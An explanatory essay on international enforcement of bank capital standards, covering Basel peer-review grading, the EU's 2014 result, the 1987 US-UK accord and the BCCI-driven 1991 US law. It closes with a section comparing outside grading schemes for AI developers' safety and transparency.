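When a member falls short, its peers give it a low grade and the Basel Committee publishes it, but there is no formal penalty. Many members have changed their rules after a review, or during one to avoid a low grade. But the European Union, which got the second-lowest grade in 2014, has kept at least two of the three rules that lowered its grade most.

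### How a lenient rule raises a capital ratio

The Basel standards set a minimum for a bank's capital, the funding that comes from its shareholders, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, so riskier loans require more capital. Suppose a bank has €10 million of capital and holds €40 million of government bonds, €100 million of home loans and €65 million of loans to small businesses. If the rules weight these at 0%, 35% and 100%, the risk-weighted assets are 0 + 35 + 65 = €100 million, and the capital ratio is 10%. The basic minimum is 8%, and Basel III added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank with a ratio below the combined 10.5%, like this one, must limit its dividends.

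If the government lets banks multiply the capital requirement for small business loans by 0.7619, as the EU does, those loans count for €49.5 million instead of €65 million. Risk-weighted assets fall to €84.5 million and the ratio rises to 11.8%. The bank now meets its buffer requirement and can pay dividends freely, but it still has only €10 million of capital, and a loss of that size would still wipe it out. The bank could instead keep its ratio at 10% and lend small businesses another €20 million without raising any capital.

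The number 0.7619 is 8 divided by 10.5, so it cancels the increase from the buffer, but only for small business loans. A government can also raise banks' capital ratios by letting them count something as capital that might not absorb losses when they need it to.

### How members grade one another

The Committee uses its peer review, the RCAP, to find rules like these. According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), the secretary general chooses a team leader, usually a senior official from a member authority, and the Committee's staff choose the assessors, who must be independent of the country under review. A review of the final Basel III rules on risk-weighted assets normally takes six assessors and about a year.

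The country first compares its rules with the standard. Two assessors then check each part line by line and list whatever might fall short, looking for differences in substance rather than wording. For each deviation they can quantify, they calculate how much it changes the capital ratios of a sample of banks, which should normally hold at least 60% of the assets of the banks the standard covers. They use their judgement for the rest. They also consider whether a deviation that does little harm today could become important within three years.

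The grades depend on what all the deviations do together:

| Grade | Effect on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the member has not adopted the standard |

The Committee grades a member on each part of the standard and on the whole. The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest grade for any part, so a member with seven compliant parts and one non-compliant part would get the third grade, which the Committee called "materially non-compliant" until 2025. Members get no credit for rules stricter than the standard, even to offset a gap elsewhere.

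The country sees a draft with provisional grades shortly before a cut-off date, which falls two and a half to three months before publication. The assessors take into account final, binding rules in place by the cut-off date, but not promises to change a rule later. The team leader can recommend a delay, ordinarily of up to three months, if the extra time would produce a much better rule.

The whole Committee must approve the report. It aims for consensus, but if some members disagree, it records their views in a footnote. The country under review may comment but has no part in the decision. A few allies of that country therefore seem less able to block a low grade than to block an FATF listing. The Committee publishes the report with the country's response, and a country that later improves its rules can ask for a new grade.

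Speaking as the Committee's secretary general, Esho (2025) said in *Just get it done* that market participants can account for the published deviations when they compare banks.

The reviews cover only the rules, not whether banks follow them or supervisors enforce them, which the FATF tries to judge when it rates effectiveness. So a good grade doesn't mean a country's banks are safe. The Committee graded Switzerland's capital rules compliant in 2013. Ten years later Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, collapsed after customers withdrew their money, even though it still reported a capital ratio well above the minimum.

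### The European Union in 2014

The EU received the best-known low grade. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) covers the nine EU countries that then belonged to the Committee. Their banks held 45% of the world's banking assets. A Canadian supervisor led the review, with experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. They tested the effects of the EU's rules on 20 banks, including all 14 EU banks that the Committee considered important to the global financial system.

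The EU got the top grade on more than half of the 14 parts:

| Grade | Parts of the standard |
|---|---|
| Compliant (8) | Scope of application; transitional arrangements; capital buffers; market risk (banks' own models); operational risk (basic and standardised approaches); operational risk (advanced approaches); supervisory review; disclosure |
| Largely compliant (4) | Definition of capital; credit risk (standardised approach); securitisation; market risk (standardised method) |
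| Materially non-compliant (1) | Credit risk (banks' own models) |
| Non-compliant (1) | Counterparty credit risk |

The overall grade was materially non-compliant. Five deviations had a material effect on some of the 20 banks' capital ratios:

| Deviation | Effect on reported capital ratios |
|---|---|
| Exemption for many derivatives contracts | Severe for five banks |
| Discount for small business loans (banks using their own models) | Significant for three banks, close to severe for two |
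| Government bonds left out of banks' own models | Significant for four banks, moderate for one |
| Splitting of home loans | Moderate for five banks |
| Lenient treatment of stakes in insurers | Moderate for two banks |

The first deviation concerns a charge for "credit valuation adjustment" (CVA). Suppose an airline is likely to owe a bank €10 million under a contract on fuel prices. If the airline's finances worsen, the contract is worth less to the bank, even if the airline never misses a payment. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against such losses, but the EU exempted contracts with pension funds, most governments within the EU and nearly all non-financial companies. The European Parliament wanted to spare companies and pension funds the cost and avoid disturbing the market for government debt. The assessors objected that the exemption gave these customers a reason to deal with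 EU banks rather than foreign ones.

The rule on government bonds matters because most large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. A model would usually give a government bond a small positive risk weight, but the EU let banks permanently exclude many of these bonds from their models and use the standard weight, which was often zero. If a model gave the bonds in the earlier example a weight of 10%, they would add €4 million to risk-weighted assets and reduce the bank's ratio from 10% to 9.6%.

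The dispute over home loans was closer. For a €90,000 loan on a €100,000 house, the EU weighted the first €80,000 at 35% and the other €10,000 at 100%, for a risk-weighted total of €38,000. The assessors thought the 35% weight was only for loans where the house was worth much more than the whole loan. Weighting the full €90,000 at 100% would more than double the capital the bank needed.

The assessors accepted that most of the large banks had far more capital than the Basel minimum. In its response, the EU added that every bank in the sample would still be well capitalised after correcting for the differences between its rules and the Basel standard. The low grade therefore reflected how the EU had written its rules rather than an imminent risk of bank failures.

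The EU also thanked the assessors for their thoroughness and accepted most of their estimates. It agreed that the CVA exemption departed from the standard, but saw little point in changing the law while the Committee was planning to rewrite its CVA rule. It said guidelines due by 2018 would limit the exemption for government bonds. It rejected the findings on insurers and home loans, arguing that EU rules were compatible with the Basel text.

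European authorities dealt with several of the assessors' initial findings before the report came out. The Committee later moved towards the EU's position on home loans, and its final Basel III standards of 2017 allow a form of loan splitting. The Committee also revised its CVA rule, most recently in 2020, which removed the EU's reason for waiting. The EU still kept the exemption in CRR III, its law implementing the final Basel III standards.

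The EU also kept the discount for small business loans, which it had described as a response to local economic conditions, to be reviewed by 2017. In 2019 it extended the discount to larger loans, with a factor of 0.7619 for the first €2.5 million a business owes and 0.85 for the rest.

### The United States on the same day

The Committee published its review of the United States on the same day, 5 December 2014, and graded it largely compliant, one step above the EU. One of the weakest parts was securitisation, the repackaging of loans into bonds, where the American rules were materially non-compliant. The Basel rules relied on credit ratings, which Congress had told regulators to stop using after agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage bonds that failed in 2008.

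By then the Committee had also reviewed Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland, and found all seven compliant overall. So the two lowest grades went to the members whose banks could do the most harm abroad.

In both cases, a legislature was responsible for one of the worst deviations. The officials on the Basel Committee come from central banks and supervisors, and can usually correct a technical rule themselves. But they can't repeal an act of Congress or overrule the European Parliament, whose members had not agreed to the Basel standards and answered to voters and businesses.

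### Who has adopted the final rules

The grades show whether a member's rules match the standard, and a separate table shows whether the member has adopted them on time. The table relies on members' own reports. Red means a member has not published a draft of a rule that is due, yellow means it has published a draft, light green means the rule is final, and dark green means the rule is in force.

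The Basel Committee gave these figures for the final Basel III standards as of 30 September 2026:

| Standard | Members where it is in force |
|---|---|
| Credit risk | About 85% |
| Operational risk | About 85% |
| Output floor | About 85% |
| CVA | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk | More than 40% |
| All of the final standards | 47% |

The output floor limits how far banks can reduce their requirements by using their own models. Once fully in effect, it prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from being less than 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

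The 47% figure makes the members look further behind than they are. Most of them already apply the rules on ordinary lending. The main gap is in the rules on market risk, which is the risk of losses on bonds, shares and derivatives that a bank trades. Esho put the market risk and CVA standards at typically around 5% of risk-weighted assets. The share is higher at banks that trade heavily, many of which are in New York and London.

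The percentages also give every member equal weight. The table leaves out Russia, which has not updated its entry since 2021. If the EU counts as a single member, 19 are left, and 85% is 16 of them. Two of the other three must be the United Kingdom and the United States, where the new credit risk rules were not yet in force. The percentages would be the same if two small members were late instead.

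### Why the final rules are late

Members agreed on most of the final rules in December 2017 and on the revised market risk rules in January 2019. Banks were supposed to start applying them in January 2022, but the Committee delayed this by a year because of the pandemic. Since then the United States has been the slowest of the large members, and the UK and the EU have both cited other countries' delays as a reason for their own.

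In July 2023 American regulators proposed rules that they estimated would raise capital requirements for large banks by about 16%. Banks campaigned hard against the rules, and regulators had not finalized them when Donald Trump won the 2024 election. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced them with three new proposals, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

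Those proposals are not yet final. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, is suing the Federal Reserve and Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision. Perera's *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (2026) reports that the group accuses Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the rules. In November the Federal Reserve asked the judge to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules. Bowman told a House of Representatives committee that she expected this soon and that it was long overdue, according to Capital's Turkish-language report *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*.

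British regulators had published nearly final rules by 2024. In 2025 they delayed the start from January 2026 to January 2027 to allow time for "greater clarity to emerge about plans for its implementation in the United States". The law firm A&O Shearman's survey *Prudential Regulation In 2026* says they were also worried about the competitiveness of British banks. At least some of the market risk rules are not due until 2028.

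EU banks have applied most of the rules since January 2025, but the European Commission postponed the market risk rules to January 2026 and then to January 2027. The second delay was meant to align the EU with other major jurisdictions and "preserve the global level playing field", according to the Commission, as quoted by A&O Shearman. By late 2025 the Commission was also considering whether to copy changes that other jurisdictions had proposed. Waiting can therefore weaken the rules as well as delay them, because it gives each government time to see what the others leave out.

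The United States delayed mainly because of its own banks and politics, and doesn't seem to have been waiting for other governments. But if every other government refuses to go first, they will all end up waiting for the slowest one.

Market risk was probably the easiest rule to put off because trading moves so readily between countries. Suppose a new rule makes a London bank hold another £200 million of capital for its trading. If shareholders expect 12% a year and lenders 3%, as in the earlier example of a strict and a lax country, the extra capital costs the bank £18 million a year. An investment fund can take its business to a New York bank that doesn't have this cost. A couple buying a house in Leeds can't easily get a mortgage there, so the British government risks less by acting alone on home loans. Esho also attributes the delays partly to how complicated the market risk rules are.

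Banks may have exaggerated how much the final rules would raise their minimum capital. Esho compared the Committee's yearly estimates for 29 large international banks. In 2017 the median bank expected an increase of about 8%, and some expected 20% to 50%. By the end of 2024 the median was close to zero and the extreme estimates had disappeared. He thinks some banks had changed their holdings to suit the new rules, and some had inflated their first estimates.

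The penalty for missing the deadline is mild. The Basel Committee will grade a member non-compliant if the member has not published final rules on risk-weighted assets by January 2028, five years after they were due. As soon as the member publishes them, the Committee will replace that grade with "to be determined" until a full review. It has scheduled the reviews of the EU and the United States for publication in the second quarter of 2029, more than 11 years after the main agreement.

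### What the grades have achieved

The best evidence that the grades work is the number of rules that members corrected. The Basel Committee's press release on the EU's result, *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), says that many of the members reviewed had already amended their regulations because of the findings.

The published grades understate this effect. If assessors find 30 deviations and the country corrects 25 of them before the cut-off date, it may well get the top grade, and a reader who sees only the grade would think its rules had been fine all along. The provisional grade probably does more good than the published one, much as the threat of an FATF listing may do more than the listing itself.

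However, a count of corrections can overstate the effect of reviews. Many deviations are small, and 25 corrections to minor definitions may add less capital than ending one exemption for derivatives. Regulators would also have made some corrections without a review, because they usually want to fix drafting mistakes they find.

The published grade put little pressure on the EU over the large deviations it kept. No other member excluded EU banks in response. Investors could in theory have demanded higher returns from the banks with the most inflated ratios, but the Committee's report doesn't name them. Investors could read that the derivatives exemption had a severe effect on five of the 20 banks, but not which five. Even the assessors saw only summary figures from the European Banking Authority, which kept the banks anonymous.

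A bank regulator's grade also doesn't trigger automatic reactions from compliance systems, as an FATF listing of a country does. An investor has to read a technical report and work out how much the deviation matters for a particular bank. It may not matter much if the bank has plenty of spare capital.

European banks became much safer in these years, despite the EU's low grade. Esho reports that the ratio of the highest-quality capital to risk-weighted assets at large European banks rose from 6.5% in 2011 to 13.5% in 2017. It's hard to give the reviews much credit for this, because the EU had put most of Basel III into law before it was graded, and investors and supervisors were also pressing banks to raise capital after the crisis. The common standard may therefore have mattered more than the grading of compliance with it.

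The UK is a rough test of whether the legislature was the main obstacle in the EU. While it was a member, it had the same derivatives exemption and the same discount for small business loans. Since it left, its bank regulator has written most of the capital rules itself, and its nearly final Basel III rules remove both, though existing derivatives contracts get a transition period. The regulator also plans to lower banks' individual requirements to make up for the lost discount, so small business lending will not need much more capital than before. Even officials who are free to follow the standard may therefore offset its effect by loosening other requirements.

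## When has access to a foreign banking market depended on meeting the standard?

The two clearest cases involve access to the United States. In 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom agreed on a joint capital standard, and Japanese banks feared that they would lose access to New York and London if Japan did not join. Since 1991 a foreign bank has normally needed a competent home supervisor to open a branch in the United States. The European Union applies a milder penalty by requiring its own banks to hold more capital when they lend to banks in countries with weaker rules.

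### How two countries set the pace

The first Basel accord grew out of a bailout. In the early 1980s several Latin American governments could not repay American banks, and the US government asked Congress for more money for the IMF, which was lending to those governments. *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) describes how Congress provided the money but also passed a law on bank capital in 1983, so that voters would not think the banks had escaped any consequences. Because stricter rules would put American banks at a disadvantage, Congress told the Federal Reserve to seek an international agreement.

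Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, took the idea to the Basel Committee in March 1984. The other members greeted it "with a yawn", according to an insider. American regulators went ahead at home and in January 1986 proposed tying capital requirements to the riskiness of a bank's assets. Most banks that commented supported the principle, but many complained that foreign rivals without such a rule could undercut them, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Quarterly Review* (1987).

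The Americans then approached the Bank of England instead of trying the whole Committee again. The Bank already weighted assets by risk, and banks in London were also losing business to Japanese competitors. The Bank disliked the standard the European Community was preparing (Tamura, 2005, *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*). The two sides began talks in the autumn of 1986 and published their proposal on 8 January 1987.

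The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), which announced the proposal, contained no threat and said only that officials hoped Japan and the other large industrial countries would follow. But Blom writes of a "not-always-subtle threat" to close the world's two main financial centres to banks with different standards. Several Japanese banks that wanted to enter the American market had to wait for their licences, and American and British policymakers urged Japan to adopt the same standards. According to Tamura, Japanese banks believed exclusion was a real possibility and would be disastrous for their foreign business.

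### What Japan won

Japan also had bargaining power. Its banks did more than a third of international lending and included seven of the world's ten largest. An agreement without them would have left American banks facing the same competitors as before.

The dispute was mainly about whether banks could count unrealised gains on shares as capital. Japanese banks owned large stakes in other companies, often bought long before at much lower prices, and sold some when they needed to cover losses. Japan's own rules let international banks count 70% of the unrealised gains, while the American and British rules counted none.

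At a Committee meeting in April 1987, most of the other members rejected Japan's request to include these gains. In June an American delegation went to Tokyo, where the Finance Ministry showed them that under the joint proposal Japanese banks would look weakest and British banks strongest, with American banks in between. Yet Moody's, an American credit rating agency, gave nine large Japanese banks its top rating and rated BankAmerica below investment grade. The Americans stopped opposing the inclusion of the gains, and by September the three countries had agreed to count 45% of them.

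Suppose a Japanese bank had paid ¥100 billion for shares that were now worth ¥300 billion. It could count ¥90 billion of its ¥200 billion gain as capital. If the shares then fell by half, to ¥150 billion, it could count only ¥22.5 billion, so it would lose ¥67.5 billion of capital even if no borrower defaulted. Japanese share prices did fall by more than half between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, though this had seemed a remote danger in 1987.

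The rest of the Committee came to the talks late. Markus Lusser, vice-president of the Swiss National Bank, warned that the way the three had proceeded could make countries less willing to cooperate. The smaller members still won some changes, mostly to what else banks could count as capital. The Committee published its proposal on 10 December 1987, and the central bank governors approved the final accord in July 1988. It required international banks to hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

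### Safer banks or costlier rivals?

Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, explains the accord mostly as a solution to a shared problem. Banks had outgrown national rules, but a government that tightened its own rules risked driving business abroad. As regulators learned more about the dangers, they saw the need for a common standard, and the United States and Britain led them to adopt one.

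*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that American politicians wanted to shift the costs of stricter rules to foreigners. On this account, they needed the rules to satisfy voters but did not want American banks to suffer. So they used the importance of the American market to ensure that Japan would be worse off if it kept its old rules.

The two explanations differ over whether Japan gained from the accord. Suppose the old arrangement was worth 10 to Japan, the accord 7, and exclusion from New York and London 2. Japan would refuse the accord if it could keep the old arrangement, but would accept it if the alternative was exclusion. If the accord was instead worth 12 to Japan because it made the banking system safer, Japan would have accepted it without a threat. Japan would sign in both cases, so its signature doesn't show which explanation is right.

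Tamura interviewed Japanese regulators and bankers and found that they saw the proposal differently. The banks thought it was an attempt to slow their growth. The Finance Ministry fought for the unrealised gains on their behalf, but it also worried about how little capital they had. The banks were not following the capital guidance it had issued in 1986, and it hoped foreign pressure would help it enforce something stronger. Blom, citing research by Hyoung-kyu Chey, reports instead that the ministry didn't believe the banks needed more capital.

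The compromise on shares weakens Oatley and Nabors's argument. At the share prices of the time, it let Japanese banks reach the 8% ratio without much difficulty, so the Americans can't have shifted as much of the cost as they might have liked. But the timing suggests pressure mattered. The Committee made little progress in the three years after Volcker's proposal, then published a draft standard within about 11 months of the British-American deal. Most members probably accepted an accord because they were worried about weak banks, and moved quickly because they feared exclusion.

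### The BCCI scandal and the law of 1991

The 1991 law was a response to the case of a large bank that no regulator supervised as a whole. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg but did no banking there, and it ran most of its business from London. William Taylor, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress in May 1991 that virtually every other major international bank had a comprehensive supervisor in its home country. *The Regulators*, part of a Senate investigation, concludes that BCCI's founders designed its structure to avoid regulation.

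Such a structure makes it easy to hide losses. If a bank's London office has a bad £50 million loan, it can sell the loan at full price to a sister company in the Cayman Islands before the British inspectors arrive. The inspectors then see a healthy office, and the loss is outside their responsibility. A supervisor is much more likely to find the loss by examining the whole group's accounts together, which regulators call consolidated supervision.

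The Federal Reserve tried to keep BCCI out of the United States, but BCCI secretly acquired shares in several American banking companies, according to Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor in *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*. Authorities in several countries shut BCCI down in July 1991, and that December Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Gail, Norton and O'Neal, in *The Foreign Bank Supervision Act of 1991*, describe the Act as a response to BCCI and to questionable dealings at the American offices of the Italian bank Banca Nazionale del Lavoro.

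Before the act, a foreign bank could open a branch with only a state licence. Under *12 USC 3105*, it now also needs approval from the Federal Reserve, which must normally find that authorities in the bank's home country exercise "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis". The bank must also give the Federal Reserve enough information to judge its application.

A sound bank can therefore fail to meet the standard because its government supervises banks poorly, which may seem unfair. But this gives the bank a reason to press for better supervision at home, much as banks in grey-listed countries may press for laws against money laundering.

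GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, shows what happened to the 96 applications that the Federal Reserve had received by 29 January 1996:

| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 45 |
| Withdrawn by the bank | 17 |
| Returned for lack of information | 5 |
| Returned because of weaknesses in existing American offices | 1 |
| Still under review | 28 |

These add up to 96, so the Federal Reserve had not formally refused anyone. A bank that expected a refusal could avoid the embarrassment by withdrawing. Some of the 17 withdrawals were partly due to problems with supervision, and others to a change of strategy or owner.

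Approved applications filed before March 1993 took an average of 574 days. The Federal Reserve then reorganised the process, and the average for later applications fell to 293 days. Its staff blamed the delays partly on the time needed to judge supervision abroad, but also on background checks and slow translations. The averages leave out banks that gave up or were still waiting, some of which presumably had the weakest supervisors.

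Eighteen of the approvals were for representative offices, which look for customers but can't take deposits or make loans. The Federal Reserve considers home supervision in these cases too, but has not generally required it to meet the full standard. A bank from a country with weak supervision could therefore open a representative office while it waited for its government to improve that supervision.

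Chinese banks, for example, faced long delays. In 1996 Congress added an exception for banks whose home authorities were still "actively working" towards consolidated supervision. The Federal Reserve used it in November 2007 to let China Merchants Bank open a New York branch, the first it had approved for a mainland Chinese bank under the 1991 act. The Fed first found that a Chinese bank met the full standard in May 2012, when it let the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) buy a majority stake in a small American bank.

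Chinese supervision had improved much by then, but it's hard to say how much the act contributed. When China created a separate bank regulator in 2003, its largest banks had many bad loans and were preparing to sell shares to foreign investors, so it would have had good reasons to supervise them better even if none had wanted a branch in New York. The exception probably helped, because it rewarded China for reforms still under way.

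The act also lets the Federal Reserve expel a foreign bank that breaks the law or takes unsafe risks. The Federal Reserve did this only once between 1993 and 1995, when it and other regulators ordered the Japanese bank Daiwa to end its American operations. Unlike the rule on entry, the order penalized the bank's own conduct. Daiwa had concealed about $1.1 billion of trading losses in New York.

### The European Union's surcharge

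A government can also penalize weak foreign supervision without closing its market. When a bank in the EU lends to a bank outside it, the lender's capital requirement depends on whether the European Commission has judged the other country's bank rules and supervision to be at least equivalent to the EU's. If so, the lender can treat the loan as a loan to a bank. Otherwise, it must treat the loan as one to an ordinary company, which usually requires more capital.

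Suppose a German bank lends €100 million to a strong foreign bank. The loan's risk weight is 20% if the foreign bank's home country is equivalent and 100% if it isn't. At the basic 8% minimum, the loan requires €1.6 million of capital in the first case and €8 million in the second. If shareholders expect 12% a year and lenders 3%, as in the earlier examples, the extra €6.4 million of capital costs the German bank €576,000 a year. It will probably pass some of that on to the foreign bank or lend elsewhere.

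The Commission adopted its first list of equivalent countries on 12 December 2014, a week after the Basel Committee published its low grade for the EU. The list included the United States, Brazil, China and India. The Commission added Serbia and South Korea in 2019. It makes these decisions under EU law and doesn't need the agreement of the Basel Committee or the country concerned.

The surcharge is a much weaker threat than exclusion, since it matters little to a foreign bank that borrows nothing from European banks. But it is easier to use, because it doesn't shut anyone out. It also gives a country a clear way to avoid it, which the 1988 accord did not always do. The accord set a risk weight of zero for loans to governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 100% for foreign-currency loans to other governments. A poor country outside the group could not earn the lower weight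 by supervising its banks better.

### The Financial Stability Board's search for holdouts

A larger group of governments tried something similar after the 2008 crisis. In 2010 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the large economies, began assessing about 60 countries and territories. It checked whether their supervisors shared information and cooperated with supervisors abroad, but did not assess whether their banks had enough capital. It first spoke privately with countries that did poorly, and warned that it would name those that refused to cooperate. Its members could then take their own measures, such as restricting financial business with those countries.

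When the FSB published its results in November 2011, it named only Libya and Venezuela as non-cooperative. Neither was an important financial centre, and Libya had just been through a civil war. The prospect of a public list may have persuaded more important countries to cooperate before the deadline. But the list could also be short because the test was easy, or because members were reluctant to name a country where their own banks did business. The FSB's exercise doesn't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations, and its members didn't close an important market to anyone as a result.

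### Why outsiders adopted the standard

Far more countries adopted the 1988 accord than had negotiated it. Quillin reports that over 100 had adopted it by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism and there was no organised effort to spread it. Supervisors and banks wanted others to see that they were following it.

The second Basel accord was less obviously useful to developing countries. Ward (2002) argued that the accord, then in preparation, relied on markets and supervisors to discipline banks, and that both failed more often in these countries. He still thought that policymakers there had "little choice but to implement it in part or in whole".

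The political scientist Emily Jones and her colleagues studied this puzzle in eleven cases across Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) describes regulators who weighed politics as well as what would suit their banks. In their wider work, Jones and her colleagues found that some governments wanted to reassure foreign investors, and some banks wanted to expand abroad. Regulators in other countries and advice from the IMF and the World Bank also influenced regulators' decisions.

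The banks' motive resembles Japanese banks' fear in 1987, although nobody had threatened these banks. A London regulator considering a Nigerian bank's application has to decide whether to trust Nigerian supervision, and this is easier if Nigeria uses a familiar standard. That is a poor reason for a government to adopt hundreds of pages of rules if its banks have no plans to operate abroad.

### Rules on paper

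Governments can adopt bank rules for show, as some do with laws against money laundering. Andrew Walter called this "mock compliance" in *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. The IMF, the United States and investors wanted these countries to adopt international standards, and openly refusing would have hurt them. Walter argues that mock compliance is most likely when real compliance would hurt powerful companies and outsiders can't easily tell whether compliance is real.

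Bad loans make it easy to disguise a shortage of capital. A bank might have capital of 10 and loans of 100, all weighted at 100%. A property company has stopped paying on loans of 6, and the bank will probably recover only half. If the supervisor makes the bank recognise the loss of 3, its capital falls to 7 and its ratio to about 7.2%, below the minimum of 8%. If the supervisor lets the bank extend the loans and pretend that the company will pay, the ratio stays at 10%. The capital rule is the same in both cases, so a foreign regulator who reads only the rule will not see the difference.

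Jones's project found similar behaviour in Angola. Two of her colleagues describe it in a chapter using the Portuguese expression "for the English to see", which refers to things done for show.

Japan did much the same after joining the accord. Share prices fell, borrowers defaulted, and the Finance Ministry was slow to make banks admit their losses. In 1998 politicians secured accounting rule changes that raised the banks' reported capital. Tamura concludes that Japan fell short of the spirit of the accord throughout the 1990s, despite pressure from international markets to comply. So the threat of exclusion got Japan to adopt a common rule, but did much less to make Japanese banks as strong as their ratios suggested.

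### When a threat to close a market works

The strongest threats came from governments that controlled a market the other country's banks needed and could act without everyone else's consent. In 1987 Britain and the United States could make such a threat only by acting together. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Japanese bank earned ¥10 billion a year in London and the same in New York, and that meeting the new standard would cost it ¥8 billion a year. If only Britain excluded it, the bank might move most of its London business to New York and lose just ¥3 billion a year, so it would rather leave London than comply. If both countries excluded it, it would lose ¥20 billion a year, and complying would be much cheaper.

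A joint threat was also easier to believe. If Britain had acted alone, London would have lost business to New York, and British banks and property owners would have asked the government to give way. By 1991 the United States could act alone, because a foreign bank that wanted an office near its American customers had to open it in the United States. The American authorities also controlled the licence themselves, whereas the Basel Committee can only publish a low RCAP grade and rely on others to react.

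The threat of exclusion puts no pressure on a bank that doesn't need the market, and that bank's government can leave supervision as it is. Exclusion still protects the country that imposes it, because a poorly supervised bank can't take deposits there. But the bank can keep taking deposits in any country that admits it, as BCCI did in dozens of countries.

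## Who grades AI developers' safety, and have low grades changed what they do?

Three private groups grade AI developers on safety or openness, and the OECD publishes ungraded reports that developers write about themselves. In the latest grades, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, ranks below Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on all three scales. Some companies have disclosed more because of grading, but there is little evidence that a low grade has made a laggard safer.

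### Four report cards

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

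The table compares the new grades with those in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the edition published that winter. An A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and anything below 0.7 is an F.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
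| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Small differences in these scores mean little. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points, and another 0.3 points in one of the six domains would have closed that gap. If three experts graded that domain, one of them could have raised xAI to a D- by giving a C instead of a D.

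SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, grades only the safety frameworks that companies publish. It last updated its online ratings in July 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains SaferAI's method and scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, for a policy it has since replaced, and OpenAI came second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but the study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%.

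Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure AI developers' openness rather than their safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including what data they trained on and how people use their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added companies that disclosed little. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they had previously published.

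The fourth scheme does not grade developers, so none is ranked last. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD uses its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* to ask developers how they carry out the code's 11 actions, and the first round in 2025 produced 25 reports. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed submissions from 20 organisations. A simpler second version followed in June 2026, and OECD (2026) asked for reports by 1 September to include in its next review.

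Readers can at least see which companies have not filed reports. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have filed substantive ones, while Meta, xAI and Mistral have filed none. The three Chinese companies in the institute's index are not based in G7 countries.

### How they compare with a mutual evaluation

FATF evaluators have several advantages over these groups:

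| | Non-public evidence | Agreed standard | Rules and results rated separately | Right of reply | Path to a better grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF mutual evaluation | Yes, including interviews in the country | Yes, the 40 Recommendations | Yes | Country comments on drafts | Follow-up reports, or an action plan |
| AI Safety Index | Survey answers, which it then publishes | No, its own indicators | Partly | Survey before grading | Advice to each company, new grades about twice a year |
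| SaferAI | No | No, its own criteria | Rules only | The study describes none | Suggestions on every criterion |
| Transparency Index | Only what companies agree to make public | No, its own indicators | Disclosure only | Companies can clarify and add evidence | Disclose more before the next edition |
| OECD reports | The OECD may ask for some | Yes, the G7 code | No ratings | Company writes the report | No grade to improve |

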